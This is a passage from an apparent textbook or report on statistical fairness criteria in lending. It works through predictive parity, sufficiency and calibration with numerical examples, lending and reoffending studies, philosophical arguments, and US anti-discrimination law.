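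Part of the apparent conflict between tests comes from how researchers interpret default. Under predictive parity, a higher default rate among Black borrowers in general is a worse outcome for them, whereas under the marginal test, a higher default rate among marginal Black borrowers is a sign that lenders treated them more leniently. The researchers report a correlation of −0.55 between the two measures across states, but it is negative because of these opposite interpretations. States with a larger default gap among all borrowers also tend to have a larger one among marginal borrowers.

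The gap in denial rates between similar applications depends on which applications are counted as similar. The researchers first compared applications by the applicant's income, the size and purpose of the loan, and whether there was a second applicant. They then added credit score, debts and down payment, and finally the recommendation of the automated system that many lenders use. Black applicants had a higher denial rate in every comparison, but the largest estimate of the gap was more than six times the smallest. The gap may shrink because the added information legitimately explains lenders' decisions, because some of it is biased or a substitute for race, or both.

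For the last row of the table, the researchers used a model to rank applicants by default risk. They then selected the lowest-risk applicants, taking as many as lenders had actually approved, and compared the racial mix of the two sets. Black applicants made up a slightly larger share of actual approvals than of the lowest-risk set. The difference was smaller when the model did not include race, because its risk estimates for Black applicants were then lower.

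Black applicants can have a higher denial rate than white applicants with similar applications, while marginal Black borrowers also have a higher default rate, if application records understate Black applicants' risk. Suppose that white applicants default at the rate estimated from their records, but Black applicants default at a rate 3 percentage points higher than estimated. A lender accepts white applicants with an estimated risk of up to 5% and Black applicants with an estimated risk of up to 4%. It will refuse a Black applicant with an estimated risk of 5% but accept a white applicant with an equally good record. Yet the riskiest Black borrowers it accepts will default at a rate of 7%, compared with 5% for the riskiest white borrowers. Whether this lender is too strict or too lenient with Black applicants depends on whether one compares applicants' records or their actual risk.

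Elzayn and colleagues find strong evidence that Black Americans have worse outcomes in the mortgage market, but say they cannot conclude whether unfair decisions by lenders are the cause. Their study does not cover interest rates or discrimination that discourages people from applying. Because it combines thousands of decisions by different lenders, a double standard at one lender might not show up in the average.

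### Comparing profits on online loans

If a lender sets a separate interest rate for each borrower, comparing profits instead of default rates offers a way around inframarginality.

Suppose a lender wants an expected return of 8% on one-year loans of $100, and recovers nothing if the borrower defaults. It must charge 13.7% interest to a borrower with a 0.95 chance of repaying, since 0.95 × $113.70 is about $108. It must charge 27.1% to a borrower with a 0.85 chance. Both loans have the same expected return, so a group's average return does not depend on how many of its borrowers are risky. If the lender mistakenly puts the second borrower's chance at 0.87, it will charge only 24.1%, and its expected return will fall to 5.5%. So if one group's loans have lower returns than other groups' loans, the lender has charged that group too little for its risk, compared with the others.

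Coots and colleagues applied this test to 79,251 loans from the online platform. They measured profit by the internal rate of return, which is the yearly interest rate at which a loan's repayments are worth the amount lent. It accounts for when borrowers pay as well as how much. They grouped borrowers by estimated race and gender, then calculated a single return from the combined payments on each group's loans.

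Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%, a difference of about $8 a year for every $1,000 owed. By this test, the platform's prices were relatively favourable to Black borrowers and men, and unfavourable to women.

The test covers only prices. If the platform had refused a random selection of Black applicants and charged the rest correctly, returns would still have been equal across races. The test also relies on estimated race and gender, and Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that such estimates can make racial gaps look much smaller than they are. They repeated the analysis after assigning each borrower to the most likely group and got similar results.

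### Risk aversion and shopping around

Comparing profits avoids the inframarginality problem completely only if the lender wants the same expected return on every loan. Many lenders want a higher return on riskier loans to compensate for the greater uncertainty. Such a lender will earn a higher average return from a group with more risky borrowers, even if it prices every loan correctly.

The platform targeted higher returns on loans where it expected to lose a larger share of the principal. Lower returns on loans to Black borrowers and men could therefore have an innocent explanation if these groups were safer, because the platform would have targeted lower returns on their loans.

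Coots and colleagues found that the platform's own targets for loans to Black borrowers and men were, on average, among the highest. They also calculated that the platform's losses of principal on these loans were among the highest, assuming that it recovered nothing after a default. If the platform had judged everyone's risk correctly, these loans should have been slightly more profitable than others. Risk aversion therefore cannot explain the gaps, and the prices for these groups were further from their targets than a simple comparison of returns suggests.

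Borrowers also choose whether to accept an offer. If men and Black applicants were better at comparing lenders, they might take the platform's loan only when it was a bargain. To test this, Coots and colleagues used applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate the profit if every approved applicant had accepted the loan originally requested. The gaps were similar, which makes shopping around an unlikely explanation, although the researchers had to use data on people who borrowed to predict profits for those who never did.

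A lender might also deliberately charge more to people who are less likely to shop around, which could produce higher profits on loans to women, for instance. Coots and colleagues do not try to rule out this explanation, because they count price differences unrelated to a borrower's risk as discrimination.

### Errors in a model that ignores race and gender

The most likely explanation is that the platform misjudged risk. It would not share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built their own model from the same information about applicants, without race or gender. This model predicted default accurately for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but substantially underestimated it for Black borrowers. It was accurate for men and slightly overestimated risk for women.

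Errors in a copy of the model don't prove that the original made the same errors, so the researchers used the interest rate as a substitute for the platform's score. The platform charged higher rates to people it rated as riskier. At any interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

This comparison also tests sufficiency directly, treating the interest rate as the lending decision, and the platform fails the test. An outside auditor can run it without seeing the lender's model, because it requires only each loan's interest rate, the borrower's group and whether the loan defaulted.

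The cause of the miscalibration is unclear. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers with the same income and credit record may differ in whether friends or family can help them in a difficult month. Yinger made a similar argument about mortgages in 1996.

The pandemic may also have affected the results, because borrowers who took out three-year loans in 2019 were still repaying them when it began. In the mortgage data, the default gap between Black and white borrowers grew at that time. Some of the shortfall in profit on loans to Black borrowers could therefore come from a shock that the platform could not have priced in. The pandemic would not explain why, in the Federal Reserve's data from 2003 and 2004, Black borrowers also became seriously delinquent more often than their scores predicted.

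When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to their model, its predictions matched actual default rates in every group, but it ranked borrowers hardly any better. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the original model gave the defaulter the higher risk 66.5% of the time, and the new one 66.7%. A lender that judged its model only by this common measure of accuracy would see almost no reason to worry about leaving out race and gender.

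The correction would matter more to applicants. If a lender adopted it to equalise profits, the researchers estimate that approval rates would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and half a point for men, and rise by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. US law does not allow lenders to use a model with this correction.

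## What happens when equal repayment rates are imposed

Suppose a lender must make repayment rates equal among accepted applicants and picks the most profitable rule that does so. In the example with 2,000 applicants, it can close the gap between 87.8% and 82.4% by accepting a safer set of applicants from group 2 or a riskier set from group 1.

### Raising one rate or lowering the other

Raising group 2's cut-off from 0.75 to 0.85 increases its repayment rate to 88.3%, which is slightly too high. To make the two groups' rates exactly equal, the lender also accepts 13 of the 240 group 2 applicants at 0.75, chosen at random. Group 2's loans fall from 540 to 313. Of the 227 people who lose a loan, about 170 would have repaid it.

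Bringing group 1 down to 82.4% is harder. Lowering its cut-off is not enough, because the group would repay at 83.1% even if the lender accepted all 1,000 applicants. To reach 82.4%, the lender would have to accept everyone at 0.40 and 0.60 and refuse 55 of the applicants at 0.95, who are the group's safest.

| Rule | Loans, group 1 | Loans, group 2 | Repayment rates | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
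| One cut-off of 0.75 | 860 | 540 | 87.8%, 82.4% | 600 |
| Group 2 raised to group 1's rate | 860 | 313 | 87.8%, 87.8% | 600 |
| Group 1 lowered to group 2's rate | 945 | 540 | 82.4%, 82.4% | 440 |

A profit-seeking lender would raise group 2's repayment rate by rejecting applicants with a 0.75 chance of repaying. It only breaks even on these applicants, so it loses no money, and the harm falls entirely on the people in group 2 who no longer get a loan. The lender can earn the full 600 at any common repayment rate between 87.8% and 88.3%. At the top of that range, group 2 gets 300 loans and group 1 gets 825, and the lender has no financial reason to prefer the rule under which it makes more loans.

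Equalizing repayment rates does cost the lender money if applicants at 0.75 are profitable. Suppose a default costs 2 instead of 3, so that the break-even probability is two-thirds. With one cut-off for everyone, the lender accepts the same people as before and expects to earn 800. With equal repayment rates, it can expect to earn at most 746. It does this by accepting group 1's applicants at 0.60, on whom it expects to lose money, and refusing 136 of group 2's applicants at 0.75. Borrowers in both groups then repay at a rate of 84.9%. Comparing these rates would not reveal that the lender refuses some applicants in group 2 while lending to riskier applicants in group 1.

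### Why the best rule can refuse the safest applicants

Baumann and colleagues work out the most profitable rule for any common repayment rate. If borrowers in both groups repay at rate r, the average profit per loan is the same in both groups (4r − 3 in the original example). Total profit then depends only on r and the number of loans.

A lender with a fixed number of loans to make therefore has no reason to care how it divides them between the groups. With enough money for 600 loans and a common repayment rate of 88.3%, it could satisfy predictive parity and earn the same profit by making 300 loans to each group or almost all 600 to group 1.

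A lender without such a limit wants to make as many loans as it can at the common rate, provided that loans at that rate are profitable. Baumann and colleagues show that the way to do this depends on whether the common rate is above or below the group's base rate:

- **Above the base rate.** The lender starts with the safest applicant and works downwards. The average repayment probability falls with each weaker applicant it adds, and the lender stops when the average reaches the common rate. This is an ordinary cut-off.
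- **Below the base rate.** Accepting everyone gives an average that is too high. The lender starts with the riskiest applicant and works upwards until the average has risen to the common rate, which leaves out the safest people in the group.

Independence and separation do not have this effect. Under independence, a lender has to accept equal shares of both groups, but it can still raise its profit by replacing an accepted applicant with a safer one from the same group, because the share accepted stays the same. Under predictive parity, the same replacement raises that group's repayment rate, so the two groups' rates are no longer equal.

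Refusing some of the safest applicants can be the most profitable choice when their group is small. In the version of the example where a default costs 2, suppose group 1 has only 100 applicants, with the same mix of scores. The lender would earn 309.5 with a single cut-off for both groups. If it uses a cut-off for each group to meet predictive parity, it does best by accepting everyone in group 1 and raising group 2's repayment rate to 83.1%, which costs it 16.7. It loses only 9.9 if it instead keeps its decisions for group 2 unchanged and refuses five or six of group 1's 40 safest applicants. Refusing these applicants is the better option when group 1 is smaller than about a quarter of group 2.

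Baumann and colleagues find the same thing in simulated populations where a repaid loan earns 7 and a default costs 3, so the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.3. One group has a base rate of 39% and the other 60%. When the groups are the same size, the best rule under predictive parity uses a cut-off of 0.44 for the 39% group and 0.08 for the 60% group. When the 60% group is a tenth of the size of the other, the best rule uses a cut-off of 0.37 for the 39% group and accepts applicants from the 60% group only if their probability of repaying is *below* 0.84.

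In both cases the group with the lower base rate faces a higher cut-off than it would without the constraint. Baumann and colleagues expect this to be common in practice, because a single cut-off usually gives that group the lower repayment rate. They also tried the constraint on predictions of reoffending, assuming that releasing someone who reoffends is a far worse mistake than detaining someone who would not. Without the constraint, the best rule was to detain anyone with a risk above 0.15. Requiring equal reoffending rates among those detained raised the cut-off to 0.27 for white defendants and lowered it to 0.05 for non-white defendants, nearly all of whom would be detained.

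### A condition for ordinary cut-offs

Zeng and colleagues give a condition under which the best rule never refuses a group's safest applicants while accepting riskier ones. The lender first applies its ordinary break-even cut-off c to everyone. The lowest repayment rate among the accepted applicants of any group must then be at least as high as the highest base rate of any group:

min over a of P(Y = 1 | score ≥ c, A = a) ≥ max over a of P(Y = 1 | A = a).

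If this condition holds, every best rule under predictive parity uses a cut-off for each group, possibly choosing at random among applicants exactly at the cut-off. The example narrowly fails the condition because group 2's accepted applicants repay at 82.4%, just below group 1's base rate of 83.1%.

If the condition fails, cut-offs are no longer guaranteed to be the best rule, but they still can be. With two groups of 1,000, a cut-off for each group is still best, whether a default costs 3 or 2. Zeng and colleagues prove that cut-offs stop being best if the group with the lower repayment rate is large enough. The proof requires its share of all applicants to exceed 2 / (2 + δ₁δ₂), where δ₂ is the share of that group whose repayment probability is more than δ₁ above break-even but too low for the stricter cut-off that equality would require. Both δ₁ and δ₂ are below 1, so the required share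 is always over two-thirds and usually much higher. With δ₁ = 0.05 and δ₂ = 0.2, it is 99.5%. Cut-offs can stop being best at a smaller share than the proof requires. In the example with a default cost of 2, this happens when group 2 makes up about 80% of applicants.

The condition holds automatically if every group's base rate is below the break-even probability. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is true of credit lending, because a default costs much more than a repaid loan earns. That is doubtful, since most applicants for ordinary loans would repay. In the US mortgage records described earlier, 91.7% of Black borrowers and 97.7% of white borrowers avoided default. If lenders turned down one white applicant in ten, and more than 38% of those would have repaid, the base rate for white applicants would be higher than the 91.7% repayment rate among Black borrowers. The condition would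 then fail if the whole market were treated as one lender.

When the condition fails, Zeng and colleagues advise using a different fairness measure. When it holds, they find that equalising the rates reduces accuracy only slightly. In one simulation, a rule with no constraint was right 78.1% of the time and had a gap of 11.3 percentage points between the groups' rates. The best rule with no gap was right 77.8% of the time. A rule estimated from 50,000 training cases had the same accuracy, but its gap averaged 3.8 points on new data, partly because of chance variation in samples of 5,000. A lender that equalises the rates on its past loans can therefore expect some gap to reappear among its next borrowers.

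Accuracy is a poor measure of what applicants lose. It counts refusing someone who would have repaid and accepting someone who defaults as equal errors, so a rule can refuse many more people in one group while overall accuracy barely changes.

### Equalising the rejected half too

Benger and Ligett show how to find every rule that satisfies both halves of sufficiency when the score is calibrated by group and takes a limited number of values.

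They draw a map for each group, with the repayment rate among accepted applicants (PPV) on one axis and the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid (FOR) on the other. Each possible rule is a point on this map. A lender wants a high PPV and a low FOR, and the map shows how far it can get with the information in its score:

1. Fix μ, the share of the group that the lender accepts. PPV is highest, and FOR lowest, if the lender accepts the people with the highest scores. If it has too few loans left for everyone at the last score it reaches, it chooses among them at random.
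2. Let s be that last score. The PPV is then s + c/μ, where c is the sum of P(sᵢ) × (sᵢ − s) over all higher scores sᵢ, and P(sᵢ) is the share of the group with score sᵢ.
3. FOR then follows from μ, PPV and the group's base rate, by the equation p = μ × PPV + (1 − μ) × FOR.
4. Repeating this for every μ traces the edge of the map. Ordinary cut-offs are the corners, and the curves between them are the rules that choose at random among people with one score.
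5. To reach a point inside the edge, the lender decides some applications by lottery, accepting the same share overall. This moves both PPV and FOR towards the base rate.

For group 2, when the lender's last score is 0.75, c = 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.04. Accepting 30% of the group gives a PPV of 0.75 + 0.04/0.30 = 88.3%, and accepting 54% gives 82.4%, the same rates as before.

A rule satisfies sufficiency if both groups have the same PPV and the same FOR, so the lender has to choose a point where the two groups' maps overlap. If the lender accepts the better risks, the common PPV must be above both base rates and the common FOR below both. The best point in the overlap is usually on the edge of one group's map and inside the other's. The lender then has to use its score less well than it could for the group whose map has the point inside it.

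In the example, the most profitable choice is a PPV of 88.3% and a FOR of 59.4%. In group 2, the lender reaches these rates with a simple cut-off of 0.85, making 300 loans. In group 1, it could achieve the same PPV with a FOR of 58.4%, so it has to raise the share of good applicants among those it rejects to match group 2. One way is to select all 700 applicants at 0.85 or above and 125 of the 160 at 0.75, then reject 6 of these 825 at random. About three of the six will be at 0.95, while more than 120 applicants at 0.75 will still get loans.

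The lender's expected profit falls from 600 to 597. Group 1 loses 41 loans and group 2 loses 240, of which 180 would have been repaid. Equalising expected repayment rates only among rejected applicants would have harmed group 2 much less. The lender could do that by refusing 66 group 2 applicants with a repayment probability of 0.75, though repayment rates among accepted applicants would still differ.

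Baumann and colleagues call a rule fair within a group if everyone it accepts has a higher probability of repaying than everyone it rejects. They prove that the best rule under sufficiency, if one exists, breaks this condition in every group but one. The breach in the example is small, but an applicant with a score of 0.95 who was rejected by lottery could reasonably object that the lender accepted people with scores of 0.75. The lender's only justification would be that it needed to reject some good applicants.

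More groups make the problem worse, because a single point must then lie on every group's map. If the maps don't overlap, only rules that give everyone in some group the same decision can satisfy sufficiency. Benger and Ligett point out that accepting everyone in one group and nobody in the other always satisfies it, because the two groups then have no members with the same decision to compare.

### Results for credit scores and reoffending scores

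Benger and Ligett applied their method to published statistics on credit scores, comparing Black and white people in the United States. They chose the rule with the highest accuracy, so without any constraint the cut-off was a repayment probability of one half.

| | Without the constraint: white, Black | With sufficiency: both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment rate, accepted | 91.0%, 78.5% | 91.2% |
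| Would have repaid, rejected | 19.8%, 12.9% | 23.5% |
| Accuracy, both groups together | 88.2% | 86.8% |

Accuracy falls by only 1.4 percentage points, but the effect on Black people is large. Their base rate in this data is about 34% by the Federal Reserve's broad measure of delinquency. Combined with the rates in the table, this implies that their acceptance rate falls from about 32% to 16%. White people's acceptance rate falls by only one or two percentage points if their base rate is between 70% and 80%. In both groups, sufficiency also increases the share of rejected people who would have repaid.

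The lender would use a cut-off score for Black applicants but couldn't use one for white applicants, because their point is inside the edge of the map. It would have to refuse some white applicants with better scores than others it accepts.

Imposing sufficiency on the Broward County reoffending data lowers accuracy from 66.3% to 65.6%. Benger and Ligett gave each of the ten COMPAS scores the reoffending rate of everyone with that score, which assumes that the scores mean the same for both races. Their best rule under sufficiency rates Black defendants high risk from a score of 5. The rule for white defendants is again not a cut-off, but the nearest cut-off is a score of 6. Among Black defendants rated high risk, the reoffending rate falls from 68.1% to 64.5%, which means the rule puts more of them in that category than the unconstrained rule did. As in Baumann and colleagues' test, requiring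 equality led to harsher treatment for Black defendants.

Both exercises maximise accuracy rather than profit, and a lender with a different cost of default would choose a different rule. The credit data also cover people with credit records, not applicants to one lender. The exercises show how unevenly the burden can fall, but not what a particular bank would do.

### Leaving some decisions to someone else

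Canetti and colleagues suggest using the rule to decide only some cases and passing the rest to another process, such as review by a loan officer. The lender sets two cut-offs for each group, accepting applicants above the higher one, rejecting those below the lower one and deferring the rest. Canetti and colleagues prove that the lender can always choose cut-offs so that both halves of sufficiency hold among the cases decided by the rule, if it treats applicants at the cut-offs randomly where necessary.

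In the example, the lender could leave its decisions in group 1 unchanged. In group 2 it would accept 313 people, reject 526 and defer 161, all of them at 0.75. In both groups, 87.8% of accepted applicants would then repay, and 54.3% of rejected applicants would have repaid.

The equality may not hold after the second stage. If the loan officer accepts all 161 people, group 2's overall repayment rate is 83.4%. If the officer rejects them all, the share of rejected applicants in group 2 who would have repaid rises to 59.1%. Even an officer who knew exactly who would repay would raise group 2's repayment rate to 91.2%, above group 1's. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no statistical guarantee for the whole process, but suggest that people might still consider it fair if the second stage never made mistakes.

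With more deferrals, the lender can equalise error rates as well, which is normally impossible when base rates differ. It defers applicants until those remaining in each group have the same mix of scores, then uses one cut-off for all of them. In the example this leaves 600 people in each group:

| Score | Decided in each group | Deferred, group 1 | Deferred, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
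| 0.85 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 160 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 0 | 160 |
| 0.40 | 40 | 0 | 160 |
| **Total** | **600** | **400** | **400** |

With a cut-off of 0.75, the lender accepts 460 people from each group, and 83.7% of them repay. The decided applicants in the two groups have the same mix of scores, so their error rates match too. But the lender has deferred 40% of all applicants, including 300 people in group 1 with the best possible score. A bank would normally send doubtful cases for review, not its strongest applicants. Sufficiency and separation still conflict once all 2,000 applicants have final decisions.

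### What the lender needs to know about rejected applicants

All these methods start from a score calibrated by group. Raising group 2's cut-off to match repayment rates requires calibration only at scores where the lender already makes loans. Lending to group 1 at 0.60, or equalising any measure among rejected applicants, also requires calibration below the old cut-off, where the lender has no repayment records.

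The lender may not be able to check Zeng and colleagues' condition, which depends on the base rate of *all* applicants. In the example, the lender's records are consistent with a base rate between 75.5% and 89.5% for group 1, and the condition fails if the true rate is above 82.4%.

Benger and Ligett show that if no score is miscalibrated by more than ε in either group, their method leaves a gap of at most 2ε in each half of sufficiency. They tested the method on income data from California, using scores calibrated on one set of people and applied to another. The average gap between men and women fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.5 among people predicted to have high incomes, and from 3.3 to 0.4 among the rest. Accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7%.

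Unlike that test, a lender does not have outcomes for everyone. Suppose 78% of group 2's applicants with a score of 0.60 would repay, as in the earlier case of a miscalibrated score. Under the rule meant to equalise both halves, 66.1% of group 2's rejected applicants would have repaid, compared with 59.4% of group 1's. The lender would still see a repayment rate of 88.3% among accepted applicants in both groups and would have no record of the error. It would also have stopped lending to group 2's applicants with a score of 0.75, so it could no longer check whether the score was accurate for them either.

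## Whether fairness or the law requires equal repayment rates

In the example with 2,000 applicants, equalising repayment rates denies loans to 227 people in group 2 who would otherwise receive them. Anyone who still wants lenders to equalise the rates has to explain why a gap between repayment rates of 87.8% and 82.4% is unfair in itself, or show that the law forbids it.

### A decision that means the same in every group

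One argument for the criterion is that other people use a lender's decision as information, and equal repayment rates remove their motive to also consider a borrower's group. An investor who buys loans may know only that the lender approved each borrower. If approved borrowers have an 87.8% chance of repaying in group 1 and an 82.4% chance in group 2, the investor has a motive to find out each borrower's group and pay less for group 2's loans.

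The argument assumes that the investor sees only the approval. A lender with a calibrated score could share the score instead, and the investor would then learn nothing more about repayment from knowing an applicant's group. So the argument supports calibration at least as well as it supports predictive parity, and calibration does not require the lender to refuse the 227 people.

Northpointe made a similar argument when it defended its COMPAS score against ProPublica. A judge who reads a high score does not know whether the defendant will reoffend, so the relevant figure is the share of defendants with that score who do.

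ProPublica published counts that allow both this comparison and its own. Here "higher risk" means a score of 5 or more out of 10:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among those rated lower risk | 35% | 29% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated lower risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |

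Northpointe's defence is roughly right about the first row, where the difference is about two standard errors, but less so about the second, where it is almost four. White defendants rated lower-risk reoffended less often than Black defendants rated lower-risk, so the ratings did not mean quite the same thing for both races.

Because the two groups reoffended at different rates, no realistic rating could have equalised all four rows. The dispute was therefore about whether the judge's position or the defendant's matters more. The first two rows show what a judge can infer from a rating, and the last two show a defendant's risk of getting the wrong rating. In lending, the investor corresponds to the judge and the applicant to the defendant.

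"Reoffended" in these data means that the police arrested the person again. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a rating could correspond to the same chance of rearrest in both groups but different chances of committing another crime.

### Equal prospects for people who are alike

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, start from a moral principle and ask which statistical criterion follows from it. The principle, like Baumann and colleagues' general criterion, compares people with the same J, the feature that justifies treating people unequally, such as need, effort or contribution. It requires that their expected benefit or harm, U, not depend on their group. The principle covers only socially salient groups, those in which membership affects how people deal with each other in many areas of life.

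Predictions are imperfect, so some people will do worse than others who are equally deserving. The principle requires only that this bad luck does not fall more heavily on one socially salient group. A court that convicts 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men violates it. Convicting innocent people born on odd dates more often than those born on even dates may not violate it, because birth dates are not socially salient. A lottery satisfies the principle even if the winners don't deserve the prize, so Loi and colleagues treat the principle as necessary but not sufficient for a fair procedure.

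They defend it mainly by appealing to intuition. They think most people would find the difference in convictions unfair even after learning that something other than race had caused it, as long as the link between race and that cause was lasting.

What the principle requires of a lender depends on J and U:

| What justifies unequal treatment (J) | Benefit (U) | What the lender must equalise |
|---|---|---|
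| Whether the person would repay | Getting a loan | Error rates (separation) |
| The lender's decision | Something that depends on repayment | Repayment rates given the decision (sufficiency) |
| The person's probability of repaying | Getting a loan | Acceptance rates at each probability |

The second row depends on two claims about lending. The first is that borrowers are better off if they repay and worse off if they default. This is plausible, since a default damages their credit record and may cost them their home. The second is that the lender's decision justifies a difference in people's prospects. This is hard to accept, because the fairness of that decision is in question.

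The third row fits lending better, at least for someone who thinks lenders may refuse people who are unlikely to repay. A single cut-off of 0.75 satisfies it exactly, because the lender accepts everyone at 0.85 and refuses everyone at 0.60 in both groups. The lender's repayment rates and error rates still differ between the groups. Loi and colleagues accept that their principle may usually support neither sufficiency nor separation, but they do not regard this as a weakness.

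Equal repayment rates would be a strange remedy for past discrimination in pay or housing, since they usually require the lender to refuse more people in the disadvantaged group. Someone might argue that a low probability of repaying does not justify a refusal if it results from such discrimination, but according to Hertweck and Heitz, people who make this argument generally favour equal acceptance rates. The argument supports equal acceptance rates only if they do not harm the group they are meant to help.

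The philosopher John Broome takes the more demanding view that people with equally strong claims to something should each have the same chance of getting it. Sune Holm (2023) argues that sufficiency and separation are justified when they give people such equal chances. Loi and colleagues doubt that they can, because groups can have equal rates even when individuals have very different chances. If the lender in the example equalises its repayment rates at 87.8%, borrowers in both groups still have probabilities of repaying from 0.75 to 0.95.

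### Hedden's labelled coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a perfectly fair predictor can violate predictive parity. He imagines people who each hold a coin with a label that gives its exact chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. The people are in two rooms, which serve as the groups:

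| Chance of heads | People in room A | People in room B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 12 | 0 | Heads |
| 0.60 | 0 | 10 | Heads |
| 0.40 | 0 | 10 | Tails |
| 0.125 | 8 | 0 | Tails |

In each room, 10 of the 20 coins should land heads. A heads prediction is right for 9 of 12 people in room A (75%) and 6 of 10 in room B (60%). After a tails prediction, the coin lands heads for 1 of 8 people in room A (12.5%) and 4 of 10 in room B (40%). Sufficiency therefore fails for both predictions. The labels are still calibrated in both rooms, because coins with the same label land heads equally often whichever room they are in.

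Hedden argues that this predictor is fair to everyone, since it ignores the rooms and uses the best information anyone could have. Because it violates predictive parity, Hedden concludes that predictive parity is not necessary for a predictor to be fair. The same argument applies to separation and several other criteria, but not to calibration by group.

Inframarginality produces the gap here, as it does in the example with 2,000 applicants. Hedden's rooms have the same base rate, so the gap comes only from how widely the chances are spread in each room. In the example with 2,000 applicants, the base rates differ, so someone could suspect that this difference is the real problem.

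Loi and colleagues reply that the rooms are not socially salient groups, so a criterion could be irrelevant to rooms and still be necessary when the groups are races. They make this reply about separation, but it also applies to predictive parity. It shows that the coin case cannot settle the question for race, but it gives no reason to think that predictive parity is necessary for race. If a person's chance of heads justifies the prediction, Loi and colleagues' own principle requires only that people with the same chance receive the same prediction, and the predictor already does that in both rooms.

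*People Are Not Coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) disputes the first premise instead. A coin's label describes that particular coin, whereas a credit score describes how often similar people have repaid. Viganò and colleagues argue that predicting a person's behavior from other people's data raises questions of fairness that the coins do not, so group criteria may still matter for such predictions.

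Borrowers do differ from coins in this way, since a lender's data can describe one group much better than another. But predictive parity does not reliably detect the problem. In the example, worse information about group 2 brought the lender closer to predictive parity. The gap in repayment rates shrank to half a percentage point when the lender could not tell group 2's applicants at 0.75 from those at 0.60.

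### Good applicants whom the lender refuses

Predictive parity also ignores everyone who did not get a loan. The full criterion covers rejected applicants, but it still does not limit the share of good applicants that a lender refuses. Loi and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Robert Long, in which a teacher marks exam papers by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students:

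| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| Received an A and deserved it | 2 | 200 |
| Received an A but deserved a B | 1 | 100 |
| Received a B but deserved an A | 100 | 1 |
| Received a B and deserved it | 200 | 2 |

Two-thirds of the As and two-thirds of the Bs are correct in each group, so a grade means the same thing for both groups and the grades satisfy sufficiency. But 200 of the 201 Muslims who deserved an A received one, compared with 2 of the 102 Buddhists. Sufficiency would be little comfort to a Buddhist student who wrote an excellent paper.

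A lender could deliberately discriminate by race using a calibrated score. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants without using race. It ignores income and credit history and scores everyone by neighbourhood. If Black and white people in the same neighbourhood repay at the same rate, the score is calibrated by race.

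Suppose strong applicants repay with a probability of 0.95 and weak ones with a probability of 0.45. In the north of a city 80% of applicants are strong, so the area as a whole repays at 85%. In the south 40% are strong, and the area repays at 65%. These shares are the same for both groups, but 800 of group 1's 1,000 applicants live in the north and 800 of group 2's live in the south. A lender with a cut-off of 0.75 could score people by area or by their own records:

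| | Group 1, scored by area | Group 2, scored by area | Group 1, scored by own record | Group 2, scored by own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 800 | 200 | 720 | 480 |
| Repayment rate, accepted | 85% | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Repayment rate, rejected | 65% | 65% | 45% | 45% |
| Good applicants accepted | 84% | 25% | 84% | 66% |

Both methods satisfy sufficiency, and both scores are calibrated by group. But scoring by area rejects 320 strong applicants from group 2 who live in the south, along with 80 from group 1. If the lender gains 1 on each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default, it also expects to earn less when it scores by area (400) than when it uses individual records (960).

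An auditor who had only decisions, scores and repayments could not tell whether the lender had ignored better information. The auditor would also need to know what other information the lender could have used, and how well it would have predicted repayment. The lender may also have had an innocent reason for not using it, because collecting and checking individual records costs money.

Credit records can also be biased. Hertweck and Heitz point out that if bank clerks are more patient with men, women will repay more often than men with the same credit history. Comparing repayment rates at each score would reveal this, provided the lender treats its new borrowers alike. If the clerks are still more patient with men, the repayment data contain the same bias as the credit histories, and the score can look calibrated when it isn't.

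Only some of these objections apply to calibration:

| Objection | Predictive parity | Full sufficiency | Calibration by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfectly informed lender with one cut-off can fail it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meeting it can require a different cut-off for each group | Yes | Yes | No |
| A lender can meet it while refusing most of one group's good applicants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A lender can meet it while ignoring useful information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
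| Biased repayment records can make it appear to hold | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two are objections to requiring equal repayment rates at all. The others show that calibration is not enough for fairness, but leave open whether it is necessary.

### Using race or sex to equalise the rates

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. Neither doctrine requires accepted applicants of every group to repay at the same rate.

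The rule against disparate treatment blocks the most obvious way to equalise repayment rates, which is to set a different threshold for each group. A lender that requires a repayment probability of 0.85 from group 2 and 0.75 from group 1 is treating people differently because of their group, even if its only aim is to equalise repayment. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), forbids creditors from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction unless the law provides otherwise. The ban applies even when considering group membership would make predictions more accurate, so it covers the correction that Coots and colleagues tested.

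A lender may still check for a gap in repayment rates between groups. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on it. According to the commentary's *Comment for 1002.6*, lenders may not use prohibited information to evaluate creditworthiness, but they may use it to test their own compliance.

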